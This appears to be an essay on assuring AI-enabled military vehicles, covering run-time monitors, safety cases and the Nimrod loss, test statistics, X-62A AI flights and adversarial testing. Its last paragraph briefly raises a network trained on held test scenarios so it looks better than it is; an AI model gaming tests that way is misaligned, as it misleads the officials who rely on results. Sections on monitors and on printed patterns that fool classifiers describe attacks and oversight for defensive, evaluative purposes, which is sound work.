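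One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Because of this risk, its designers ranked preventing collisions last in their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying.

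The designers also needed to know what pilots would regard as interference. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Engineers used the results to decide that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would have pulled up by then, so the system acts only when the pilot probably won't pull up.

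This works for the F-16 because pilots are usually competent, so the monitor can leave them in control when it is unclear whether they have made a mistake. A poorly understood network may need a monitor that intervenes more readily. How readily a monitor should intervene also depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Lift doors should reopen whenever something might be in the way, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds. A false alarm could stop an uncrewed supply vehicle in view of enemy artillery, and an enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could cause one deliberately.

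### When no fallback is safe

Stopping is a good backup for many ground vehicles, but an aeroplane can't stop in the air. Engineers can have it circle in a safe area instead, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that keeps it clear of another spacecraft nearby. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) describes controllers trained for spacecraft inspection. Researchers at AFRL and elsewhere tested them on small drones with run-time assurance.

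Whether these fallbacks are safe depends on the surroundings. Circling uses fuel and is a poor choice within range of enemy missiles. The backup also depends on the vehicle performing as expected. If a wet surface reduces the braking in the earlier example from 5 to 4 m/s², the vehicle needs 60 m to stop, and a monitor that still switches at 50 m will let it overrun by 10 m.

Two safe backups can also conflict. Pulling up to avoid a hill may take an aircraft into the path of another one above it. Lockheed Martin and the US government have combined ground and mid-air collision avoidance into one system, so that it accounts for both dangers when choosing a manoeuvre. Combining limits becomes harder as engineers add more of them, because they have to show that some acceptable command always exists.

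For some weapons, no fallback is safe for everyone. If Patriot's software can't determine whether a track is a missile or a friendly jet, firing may kill the jet's crew, and holding fire may kill the people the missile is aimed at. Engineers could make "hold fire" the fallback, but they would have to decide which risk to accept, and that decision can't be derived from a barrier function. Commanders can avoid some of these cases by restricting the operating conditions, for example by using an uncrewed vehicle only on routes where it can stop without endangering anyone.

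## Assurance cases and the confidence they justify

An official deciding whether to approve an uncrewed vehicle may have a proof about its monitor, simulation results for its neural network and a training plan for its operators. None of these shows on its own that the vehicle is safe to use. An assurance case is an explicit argument that connects such evidence to a conclusion about a stated use. An assurance case limited to safety is usually called a safety case. In Britain, the people accountable for risks to life in military flying must have one, as the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* explains.

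Many older standards give each safety function a level based on its risk and list the development measures that each level requires. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that this approach doesn't work for learned components. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 uses, while learned classifiers typically made an error once in 10 to 1,000 cases. An assurance case lets engineers argue that something else, such as an independent monitor, makes up for the classifier's errors, though it doesn't make those errors less frequent.

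### A small case for a taxiing aircraft

Suppose engineers want approval for an uncrewed aircraft to taxi along one runway, in daylight and dry weather. Their main claim is that the aircraft is adequately safe for this use. They support it with a smaller claim about each hazard, and each of these needs evidence and depends on assumptions:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays on the pavement | Simulated and real taxi runs | The camera's images resemble those in the runs |
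| It stops before hitting anything | Tests of obstacle detection and braking | The surface is dry, and obstacles are large enough to detect |
| If the network fails, the monitor stops the aircraft in time | Proof of the switching rule | GPS is working |

The argument that connects these claims to the main one is that the table covers every serious hazard and that the engineers have reduced each risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The first condition is easy to overlook. If the engineers forgot that leaking fuel could start a fire, the aircraft could be unsafe even if every row in the table were true.

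Assumptions are also easy to miss. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It depends on body heat showing through their clothing, so the operating company may have to restrict what they wear.

A good case also deals with counter-evidence. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of challenge. A rebuttal is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a run in which the aircraft rolled onto the grass. An undercutting challenge is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, if the engineers did all their runs before noon and every run succeeded, the discovery that TaxiNet failed on clear afternoons would still undercut their evidence.

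Hawkins recommends that engineers look for both kinds of challenge each time they add a layer of claims, before they go into more detail. He also wants them to separate the argument about hazards from arguments about the quality of the evidence, such as whether competent people labelled the images. Mixing the two may make the main argument hard to find.

### Why a fixed case goes out of date

An assurance case describes a system and its surroundings at the time of writing. If developers retrain the taxiing aircraft's network, a mechanic moves its camera or the airport repaints its runway, the old test runs may no longer support the claims. Engineers can revise the case after a change they know about, but the weather can also change during a trip to conditions outside the case's assumptions.

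A dynamic assurance case is meant to keep up with both kinds of change. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), which DARPA's Assured Autonomy program helped fund, suggests updating the case's parts at different speeds. The written argument is meant to convince people, so they should revise it between missions. During a mission, the vehicle needs something a computer can act on, such as the probability that a claim still holds. The paper covers only how to calculate that probability, and leaves for later work how the results of one mission should change the written argument before the next.

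### Estimating whether the aircraft is within two metres

Asaadi and colleagues worked with an industrial partner's uncrewed aircraft, which steered using a neural network's estimates of its position and heading, as Boeing's test aircraft did with TaxiNet. The claim was that the aircraft stays within 2 m of the centreline, a limit the partner had based on interviews with professional pilots.

To calculate the probability of this claim, the researchers built a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a model of how several uncertain quantities affect one another over time. It divides the runway's width into nine strips, seven of them within the 2 m limit, and gives each strip a probability of containing the aircraft. The calculation works roughly as follows:

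1. The model starts from its previous probabilities and the neural network's previous estimates, which the steering software has acted on. From these it predicts where the aircraft is now.
2. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, estimates the aircraft's position from the new image.
3. An outlier detector checks whether the image is unlike the training data. If it is, the model no longer treats the image as a good indicator of position.
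4. The model combines this information and adds up the probabilities of the seven strips within the limit.

Suppose the prediction gives a 90% chance that the aircraft is within the limit, or odds of 9 to 1. If the new image is four times as likely to come from an aircraft outside the limit as from one within it, the odds fall to 9 to 4, or a chance of about 69%. The researchers decided to reject the claim that the aircraft is within the limit once the chance of being outside reached 30%, so this image would be just enough to reject it. The system turns such results into a command to continue, slow down or stop. It can also forecast about two seconds ahead, a period the researchers chose based on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the limit.

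The model was tested in a flight simulator under conditions that were not used to build it. In the table, a violation means the aircraft was more than 2 m from the centreline, and a false alarm means the system reported a violation when there was none. The first three rows are for a neural network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for one trained in clear weather.

| Conditions | Violations caught by the neural network alone | Violations caught by the model | False alarms, network alone | False alarms, model |
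|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 07:30 | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear, 10:15 | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear, 11:45 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The model's most impressive result was in overcast weather at 12:15, when it caught nearly every violation and the neural network alone missed almost all of them. In those conditions, however, the model also raised a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was within the limit. On clear late mornings, it still missed one violation in five.

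These figures measure only how well the model sorts cases at one threshold. An official would also need to know whether the model's probabilities are calibrated before using them in an assurance case. All the runs were simulations at constant speed, and Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive.

The claim would also be accepted when the model gives no information about the aircraft's position, unless engineers added a separate rule for unfamiliar conditions. When its inputs are unlike the data used to build it, the model spreads its probability evenly, which the researchers count as an advantage. But if all nine strips get equal probability, the seven within the limit add up to 78%, leaving a 22% chance of being outside, which is below the 30% threshold.

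### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Assurance cases have been used for longer in conventional aviation, where one failed to prevent a disaster. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression. The Nimrod's safety case had been finished the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review (2009)* that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss.

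BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the case and a Ministry of Defence project team completed it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority lists several claims in the case that were false:

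- a fire detection and suppression system protected the area around the duct (it had neither);
- crews used the duct only when starting the engines (they also used it throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning);
- insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside (the insulation had gaps and was in poor condition, and some parts had none);
- a fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours (the fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988).

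If the leak rate was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks in a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop all year. People who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected several of these mistakes, but hardly any of them knew the safety case existed.

The case also missed the most likely source of the fuel. During refuelling, a valve just ahead of the duct could release fuel that ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped in through the joints. Earlier incidents had shown that this could happen.

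These errors rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is evidence, but much of this one predated changes to the aircraft. Engineers had added equipment to the hot-air system in about 1979 and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989. The aircraft had also aged, and the RAF was using it more heavily. In Hawkins's terms, these changes undercut the safety record, while the maintenance records directly rebutted the claim about leaks. In November 2004, before the case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been taken as a warning.

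### Incentives to call the aircraft safe

The failure involved more than honest mistakes. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's summary, which describes how each organization allowed the case to be accepted. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was in both groups. At the 2004 handover meetings, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work properly, but deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

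The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest the team had graded an explosion in that area as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.

None of these organizations had much to gain, at least in the short run, from finding a serious fault. Finding one could have led to expensive repairs or a grounded fleet, while the ministry's logistics organization was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years. Haddon-Cave complained in a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that safety cases in general tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted, and he thought consultants often made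 them long to justify their invoices.

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but change how it produced them:

- the armed forces or their regulator should write and maintain them, instead of paying industry to do it;
- operators and maintainers should have a major role;
- each case should be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk;
- their name should change to "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety.

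He later told the *Piper 25* Oil & Gas UK Conference that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. The review also led to the creation of the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator, according to Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement organization. But the new name for safety cases was not widely adopted, and the authority's own manual still uses the old one.

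### How defenders of safety cases answered

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that the safety case method itself is at fault. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety specialists, she said that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She thinks reviewers share this confirmation bias, and she prefers detailed rules based on what has worked before. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

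Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, so he does not draw that conclusion from his own investigation. Wilkinson, a former regulator of offshore oil platforms in Britain, defends them similarly in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He considers the Nimrod case a seriously flawed model. He argues that a strong regulator has to challenge each case, and that Leveson gave this too little attention. He also cites a 2003 review of the British system that found good support for the view that safety cases helped companies identify and control hazards.

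The Nimrod safety case was a bad one, but if defenders can dismiss every failure as a bad example, nothing could count against the method. They need evidence that organizations using safety cases have fewer accidents than they would without them. This is hard to get because major accidents are rare and have many causes. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020), by three researchers who work on the method at the University of York, concedes that the evidence for its value is poor, but adds that the same is true of most safety activities.

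Leveson's alternative, detailed rules, is also harder to apply to learned systems. Such rules work best when engineers have decades of experience with similar machines, and nobody has that with neural networks that steer aircraft. For now, officials may have to rely on an argument written for the particular system, which makes it more important that somebody tries to refute it. The two sides are closer on this point, as a reply in the same mailing-list exchange suggests that safety cases increase the need for adversarial review.

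### Whether confidence in an argument can have a number

Asaadi and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft was within 2 m of the centreline, an event that engineers can measure. Other researchers have tried since the 1990s to quantify confidence in a whole argument. For example, experts could assign a probability to each smaller claim, and engineers could combine these probabilities.

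The result depends on how the claims are related. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and experts are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If they are all true or all false together, perhaps because they depend on the same simulator, the chance is 95%. If no two of them can be false at once, the chance is 50%. An official therefore can't interpret the combined figure without knowing how the claims are related. Asaadi and colleagues also point out that these methods rely on subjective data, which makes their results hard to validate.

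A calculation based on the Nimrod case's claims would probably have produced high confidence, because it would have included the very low leak rate and the fire suppression system that didn't exist. It would also have left out the fuel from the valve, because the writers had not identified that hazard.

An important advantage of numbers is that people can check them. A maintainer could have disproved the leak rate with a year of repair records, whereas "leaks are unlikely" would have been harder to dispute. Engineers should therefore put numbers on claims they can compare with measurements, such as leak rates, stopping distances and positions on a runway. A single number for the whole argument is much harder to defend, and an official would probably learn more from a list of the argument's weakest assumptions.

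### Whether the developer should write the case

It makes sense to have developers write at least part of the assurance case because they know their system best, especially if it has learned components. An air force can inspect a fuel pipe itself, but it may not know which images were used to train a network or which failures the developer saw along the way. Developers can also still change the design when the case reveals a problem.

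The argument against having manufacturers write the assurance case is that they are judging their own work, usually with a sale or a payment at stake. The Nimrod's manufacturer also lacked knowledge that the users had, such as how often crews used the hot-air duct. British military regulation now makes the operator responsible for the case. This follows the principle, from Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, that the people a failure would directly affect should organize safety.

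Haddon-Cave's recommendation would allow the regulator to write the case, and a regulator is poorly placed to challenge a case it has written.

Adler and Klaes describe a more practical division. Each supplier writes a case for its own component and states what it assumes about the rest of the system. The manufacturer combines these into a case for the whole machine, and the operating organization argues that the machine is safe where it will be used. For the taxiing aircraft, the developer might state that the network's estimates are reliable only in daylight. The air force would then have to show that it never taxis the aircraft at night.

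Someone outside these organizations still has to look for faults in the assurance case. QinetiQ's role shows that calling an adviser independent is not enough. The security testers in DARPA's HACMS program are a better model, because their job was to break in, and they had the source code and six weeks to do it. Reviewers of an assurance case could have similar access to the system and its records, and their employer could judge them by the faults they find.

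### Finding defects with language models

A defeater is a reason to doubt part of an assurance case. Several groups have recently worked on finding and tracking defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard way to describe and manage them, so that doubts raised during development aren't lost before approval.

Language models can also suggest defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) calls this work promising but says the tools cover a limited range of defects and depend on human judgment. Because a model can produce a long list of weak objections, *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) studies how to assess their quality automatically. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses language models to review whole cases, which earlier systems had not tried. Much of the earlier work used GPT-4-generation models. Current models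 are far more capable, so some of the limits researchers found have probably eased.

A better model would still need access to the facts. Given only the Nimrod safety case, it could have flagged that many hazards were still open and that proof of a fire suppression system was missing. It would have needed drawings of the aircraft or an inspection report to establish that there was no such system. With the maintenance records as well, it could quickly have found that the leak rate was wrong. Organizations that want to use these tools should connect them to test results and repair logs.

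Several research groups have used GPT models to write assurance cases. This could worsen the problems Haddon-Cave described, because long, convincing documents would take very little effort to produce. If the same model writes and reviews a case, it may miss the same errors both times, much as a monitor may fail along with a controller that uses the same camera.

Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may help partly by making engineers understand their own system better, which might not happen if software did the work. If they are right, a developer who has a language model write the safety case would lose much of the benefit.

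## What testing can and cannot show

Most of the evidence in an assurance case comes from tests. A test record is also the simplest reason to trust a machine, because people expect a drone that has flown home 200 times to do it again. That expectation is reasonable if the drone hasn't changed, the next trip resembles the earlier ones, and 200 trips are enough for the risk involved.

It is hard to make tests resemble the conditions an autonomous system will meet. The Department of Defense's guidebook for testers lists weather, terrain, bystanders, enemy actions and teammates among the things that vary, and estimates that they could easily combine in billions or trillions of ways. Even 30 conditions with two settings each, such as wet or dry and day or night, give 2^30 combinations (about 1.07 billion), which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

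Testers therefore have to choose a sample. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair of settings for those 30 conditions at least once. They would catch a fault that always appears when fog coincides with a wet runway, but could miss one that also requires low sun, or one that appears in fog and rain only one time in 20.

### Mixing real and simulated tests

The guidebook recommends "live, virtual and constructive" testing, which mixes real and simulated parts. Live tests use the actual machine in a real place, virtual tests usually put people into a simulated environment, and constructive tests use computer models of the systems involved. In one mixed test in December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A, the US Air Force's modified F-16, in real flight against simulated enemies, according to The Aviationist.

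A program would normally begin with models and add real parts as the software matures. Engineers can also fly the software on substitute aircraft. The guidebook suggests starting with simulated physics, then moving to a small drone, a jet such as the X-62A, and finally the intended aircraft. Testing in stages finds many faults while they are still cheap to fix, but the department warns that results from a substitute may not carry over to the intended aircraft.

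A simulator can also leave out the condition that causes a failure. The researchers who tested TaxiNet found its problem with shadows only because their simulator drew them, and no number of runs without shadows would have revealed it. Testers therefore need some live trials just to check the simulator, in which they repeat a simulated manoeuvre and compare the results.

### Testing before and after deployment

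Traditionally, the contractor tests a weapon first, government testers check it during development, and operational testers then try it in realistic conditions. The guidebook recommends overlapping these stages in continuous testing, with automated tests after each software update and a "single test team" that learns from each result. Testing would continue after deployment, with monitoring and with red teams, groups that try to make the system fail. The department reasons that complete testing beforehand is often impossible and that many of the worst failures are very rare.

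Armed forces also use weapons in ways nobody tested. The department's example is the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later used it against moving vehicles, and they could work out new techniques themselves. But if an army sends an autonomous vehicle to a country that drives on the other side of the road, testers have to establish whether the vehicle can adapt.

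A system that keeps learning in the field may change without anyone deciding to change it. The guidebook describes a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers might barely notice the change until the vehicle will not cross a ploughed field. The department calls test results for such a system a "snapshot" of performance.

Continuous testing could keep the evidence up to date, but according to the guidebook, contracts may not provide for it and current policy doesn't always support it. Engineers can reduce the work by isolating safety-critical code, so that changes to other code need only limited tests.

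### Recording a system's internal decisions

If a drone flies past its target, an observer can't tell whether the camera failed, the network failed to detect the target, or the planning software chose another one. Each fault needs a different repair. The guidebook recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which means recording a system's sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to its decisions.

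These records can also expose lucky successes. A vehicle might stop in front of a barrier because it has mistaken the barrier's shadow for a ditch. A tester who only counted outcomes would record a success, but the vehicle could hit the same barrier on a cloudy day.

Some components are much easier to record usefully than others. A route planner can log the routes it considered and the score it gave each one, but a neural network can log millions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. The department concedes that instrumentation may not make such components understandable, and that testers currently lack the resources for instrumentation. Explanation methods may help if they accurately describe what the network computed.

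### Certifying one task at a time

The guidebook also describes task-based certification, in which a system earns authority gradually, as a trainee pilot does. Officials might first let an aircraft taxi alone in daylight, then at night, and then among other aircraft. They would withhold permission for any task the aircraft had not yet shown it could do. Testers break each task into smaller ones and set measures such as accuracy, time and safety.

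This is a sensible way to bring a new machine into service, because the army gets some use from it while testing continues, and each claim is narrow enough to test. However, passing two tasks separately doesn't show that a system can do both at once. An aircraft might follow the centreline and avoid obstacles well in separate tests, yet lose the line whenever it steers around something. The department warns that parts that perform well alone may fail in combination.

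The comparison with trainees can also mislead. A driving examiner who sees a learner stop for one cyclist can assume that the learner would stop for a cyclist in a different coat. Nobody can safely assume this about a neural network, so a test long enough for a person may be far too short for a machine.

### The most that a record without failures can prove

Even a perfect test record leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If a system fails on a fraction p of trials, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, testers set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

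p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a run of n successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound is the highest failure rate that the trials can't rule out, not an estimate of the actual rate. A system that succeeds in all 21 trials may be nearly perfect, but it could also fail about one time in eight. One failure in 21 trials raises the bound to about 21%. To show a failure rate below 1%, testers need 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one.

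The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. Civil aviation regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop 342 years. Testing therefore can't replace the design arguments, independent monitors and proofs that engineers use to support claims about very rare failures.

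The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same throughout, and the test conditions match those of its future use. Ten landings in one afternoon, in the same wind and light, may provide little more evidence than one. People also have to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. Directive 3000.09 doesn't specify how many successful flights would be enough.

Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on difficult conditions. If low sun occurs on 1% of trips, they would need about 30,000 ordinary trips to see it 300 times. If they instead arrange 300 trips in low sun and none fails, the failure rate in low sun is probably below 1%, and low sun probably causes failures on at most about one trip in 10,000 overall. But they still have to test the conditions found on the other 99% of trips, and they have to know beforehand that low sun is difficult.

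### AI agents in fighter aircraft

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program produced the best-known test record of a learned system in a combat aircraft. In September 2023 its AI agents flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, as Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, an Air Force account by Kohler (2024), reported that the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Over 21 test flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

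Officials refused to release the win rate, citing national security. Ryan Hefron, who managed the program, told reporters that asking who won didn't necessarily capture the nuance of the testing. He was partly right, because the team mainly wanted to learn how to fly such software safely. But pilots need an estimate of the software's chance of winning to calibrate their trust. Keeping the win rate secret makes sense if releasing it would help an enemy, as long as the pilots and officials who rely on the software can see it.

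Two more series of X-62A tests became public in 2026. In the first, students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School flew a missile-evasion agent from Lockheed Martin. The company reported more than 100 "test points" and said the agent's skills had transferred well from simulation to real flight. A test point is usually a single planned manoeuvre or measurement, and one flight can include many, so the total is not a count of independent trials. The Aviationist's account, which draws on the company's press release, doesn't include the number of successful evasions.

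In the second series, an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. The agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, which doesn't give the number of attempts. If the agent made only 27 attempts and their outcomes were independent, the bound on its failure rate would be 10.5%. If all the intercepts in a flight tended to succeed or fail together, there would be eight independent trials, and the bound would be 31%.

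By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 that engineers had converted for such tests. DARPA (2026) describes this as a step in its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements program, which aims to move from dogfights to combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. The conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* that the modified jets began airworthiness flights only in June. DARPA's announcement doesn't give the number of AI flights or any results, so it can't be used to estimate reliability.

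### What the changing software does to the record

The published information about Air Combat Evolution's 21 flights is not enough to conclude from the formula that the AI would need a safety pilot's rescue on at most 13% of flights. The published statement about safety pilots covers only the dogfights, and nobody has said how many of the 21 flights included a dogfight. More importantly, the formula assumes that the same system flew every time.

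Engineers sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. If they changed it before every flight, the 21 flights would be single successes by 21 different systems, and one success gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. The actual evidence is stronger, because most of each version was probably the same as the last. But engineers can count earlier flights as evidence for the current version only if they have an argument that their changes didn't make the system worse. Even changes meant to improve a system can make it worse, as extra training did with one version of TaxiNet.

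After each change, engineers can rerun the old scenarios in simulation, which partly shows whether earlier test results still hold. They can also use the trend in failures over time to predict when the system will be good enough, a method the guidebook recommends. This method works best if most changes fix faults that tests have found. The department cautions that most such models don't account for changes in the environment. A trend also can't reveal a rare fault introduced by the latest update.

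Frequent changes were still right for a research program. The guidebook distinguishes experiments, which explore what a system can do, from tests that support certification. A team that had frozen its software after the first flight would have had test results that were easier to interpret, but a worse agent. An official who has to approve the system needs results from a version that stays fixed, so at some point developers must stop changing it and restart the count of tests from zero.

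The flights did show that learned software can control a real fighter through close, fast manoeuvres, which simulation alone could not have established. The X-62A's safety limits and pilots also made it possible to try new versions of the software quickly without an accident. A single successful flight can prove that something is possible, but is poor evidence of how often it will work.

The agents have kept improving. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*, from September 2026, describes mock dogfights between AI-enabled aircraft as routine. Certification has been slower. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School, said in April 2024 that there was no pathway to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning. In July 2026, as a DARPA manager, he said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and whether it is trustworthy.

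### Testing against an adversary

A failure rate from ordinary tests can be almost meaningless against an enemy, because it assumes that conditions arise by chance and an enemy can choose them. If an image classifier makes a serious mistake on one picture in a million, testers will probably never see it. But an enemy who finds a pattern that causes the mistake can paint that pattern on every lorry, and the classifier will then fail nearly every time.

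DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception program (GARD), which began in about 2020, worked on defences against such attacks and ways to test those defences. Its teams released a shared test platform, a library of attacks and defences, and data sets. One data set contains more than 1,000 photographs, taken in public places, of printed patterns that researchers at the non-profit MITRE had designed to make software detect objects that weren't there. Changes in distance, light and viewing angle made many of the attacks fail. Some still worked, occasionally even against software the patterns' designers had not been able to examine.

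Attackers can also adapt. Researchers have repeatedly found that a defence which stops every attack its inventors tried will fail against an attacker who knows how it works. A useful test therefore gives the attacker that knowledge and enough time to exploit it. The shared platform makes such tests easier to repeat, which has probably been more valuable than any single defence from the program.

Most of this work concerned individual models in laboratory conditions. A later DARPA program, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to find out which attacks work against complete military systems in the field. It plans to build a red team that specializes in AI and can try attacks such as tampering with training data or deceiving sensors. A pattern that fools a classifier on a laptop may fail against a drone that also has radar, but the complete drone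 has more parts that attackers can interfere with.

A failed attack proves little unless the attackers had enough skill, time and access, so a report that a red team found no weaknesses should describe all three. The guidebook adds that testers' assumptions about an enemy may be wrong.

### AIQ and guarantees about capability

DARPA's AI Quantified (AIQ) program aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, so that officials would not have to rely on test scores alone. It considers capability at three levels: a specific problem, a class of problems, and a broader natural class that people would recognize as one ability. For a drone, these might be recognizing a tank in one photograph, recognizing tanks in aerial photographs, and recognizing military vehicles in general.

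Mathematicians can already give a guarantee at the middle level if the test questions are a random sample. Suppose a system answers 900 of 1,000 such questions correctly. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error at 95% confidence to

√(ln 40 ÷ (2 × 1,000)) ≈ 0.043.

The system's true accuracy on questions from the same source is therefore between about 86% and 94%. The same calculation works for any system, however complicated, because it doesn't depend on how the system works.

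Because the guarantee is limited to photographs "from the same source", it covers new photographs from the same collection but not ones from another country, in snow, or of vehicles under camouflage nets. To extend it, researchers need a mathematical account of how the new cases relate to the old ones and how the system handles the difference. AIQ's aim is reasonable, since testers could use even a partial account to identify which new conditions need fresh trials. But a guarantee that rests on assumptions about the battlefield would still need evidence that those assumptions are true, as the proofs about taxiing did.

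### Independent testers and the 2025 cuts

Testers also need a reason to look for failures. A developer that tests its own system can choose easy conditions, stop after a good week or blame each failure on faulty equipment. Congress set up an independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, more than 40 years ago. According to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), which opposes the recent cuts to the testing office, Congress was responding to concerns that the armed services weren't testing weapons adequately and that lawmakers weren't getting the information they needed.

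Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), said that some of the office's work was redundant or not required by law and did not support agility. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported that the office went from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Hegseth also ordered it to drop most of its contractors, 100 to 200 people, and expected to save about $300 million a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

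The case for the cuts is that slow or duplicated tests keep useful weapons from soldiers who need them, and some delays are certainly wasteful. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programs on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halt in one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

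The staff said the cuts made it more likely that weapons with undocumented shortfalls would reach troops. They have an interest in saying so because their own office lost people. The audit's published summary doesn't identify a defective weapon that got through because of the cuts, but that is weak reassurance, since fewer testers would make such a weapon harder to find.

Fast-track programs are a particular concern. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs in a streamlined route that skips some of the usual acquisition steps, according to Scanlon (2026), *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of this route. Its staff told GAO that the services might use the route to avoid certain tests. Cheap drones with frequently updated software are well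 suited to fast purchase, but their test results also go out of date soonest.

In continuous testing, testers work beside developers all year. They learn more about the system and can get faults fixed sooner, but they may come to share the developers' hopes for it. Developers can also train a neural network on the test scenarios, making it look better than it is. The Pentagon could keep the shared team and still have a separate office hold back some scenarios until the end. That office would need enough experts to write good scenarios.

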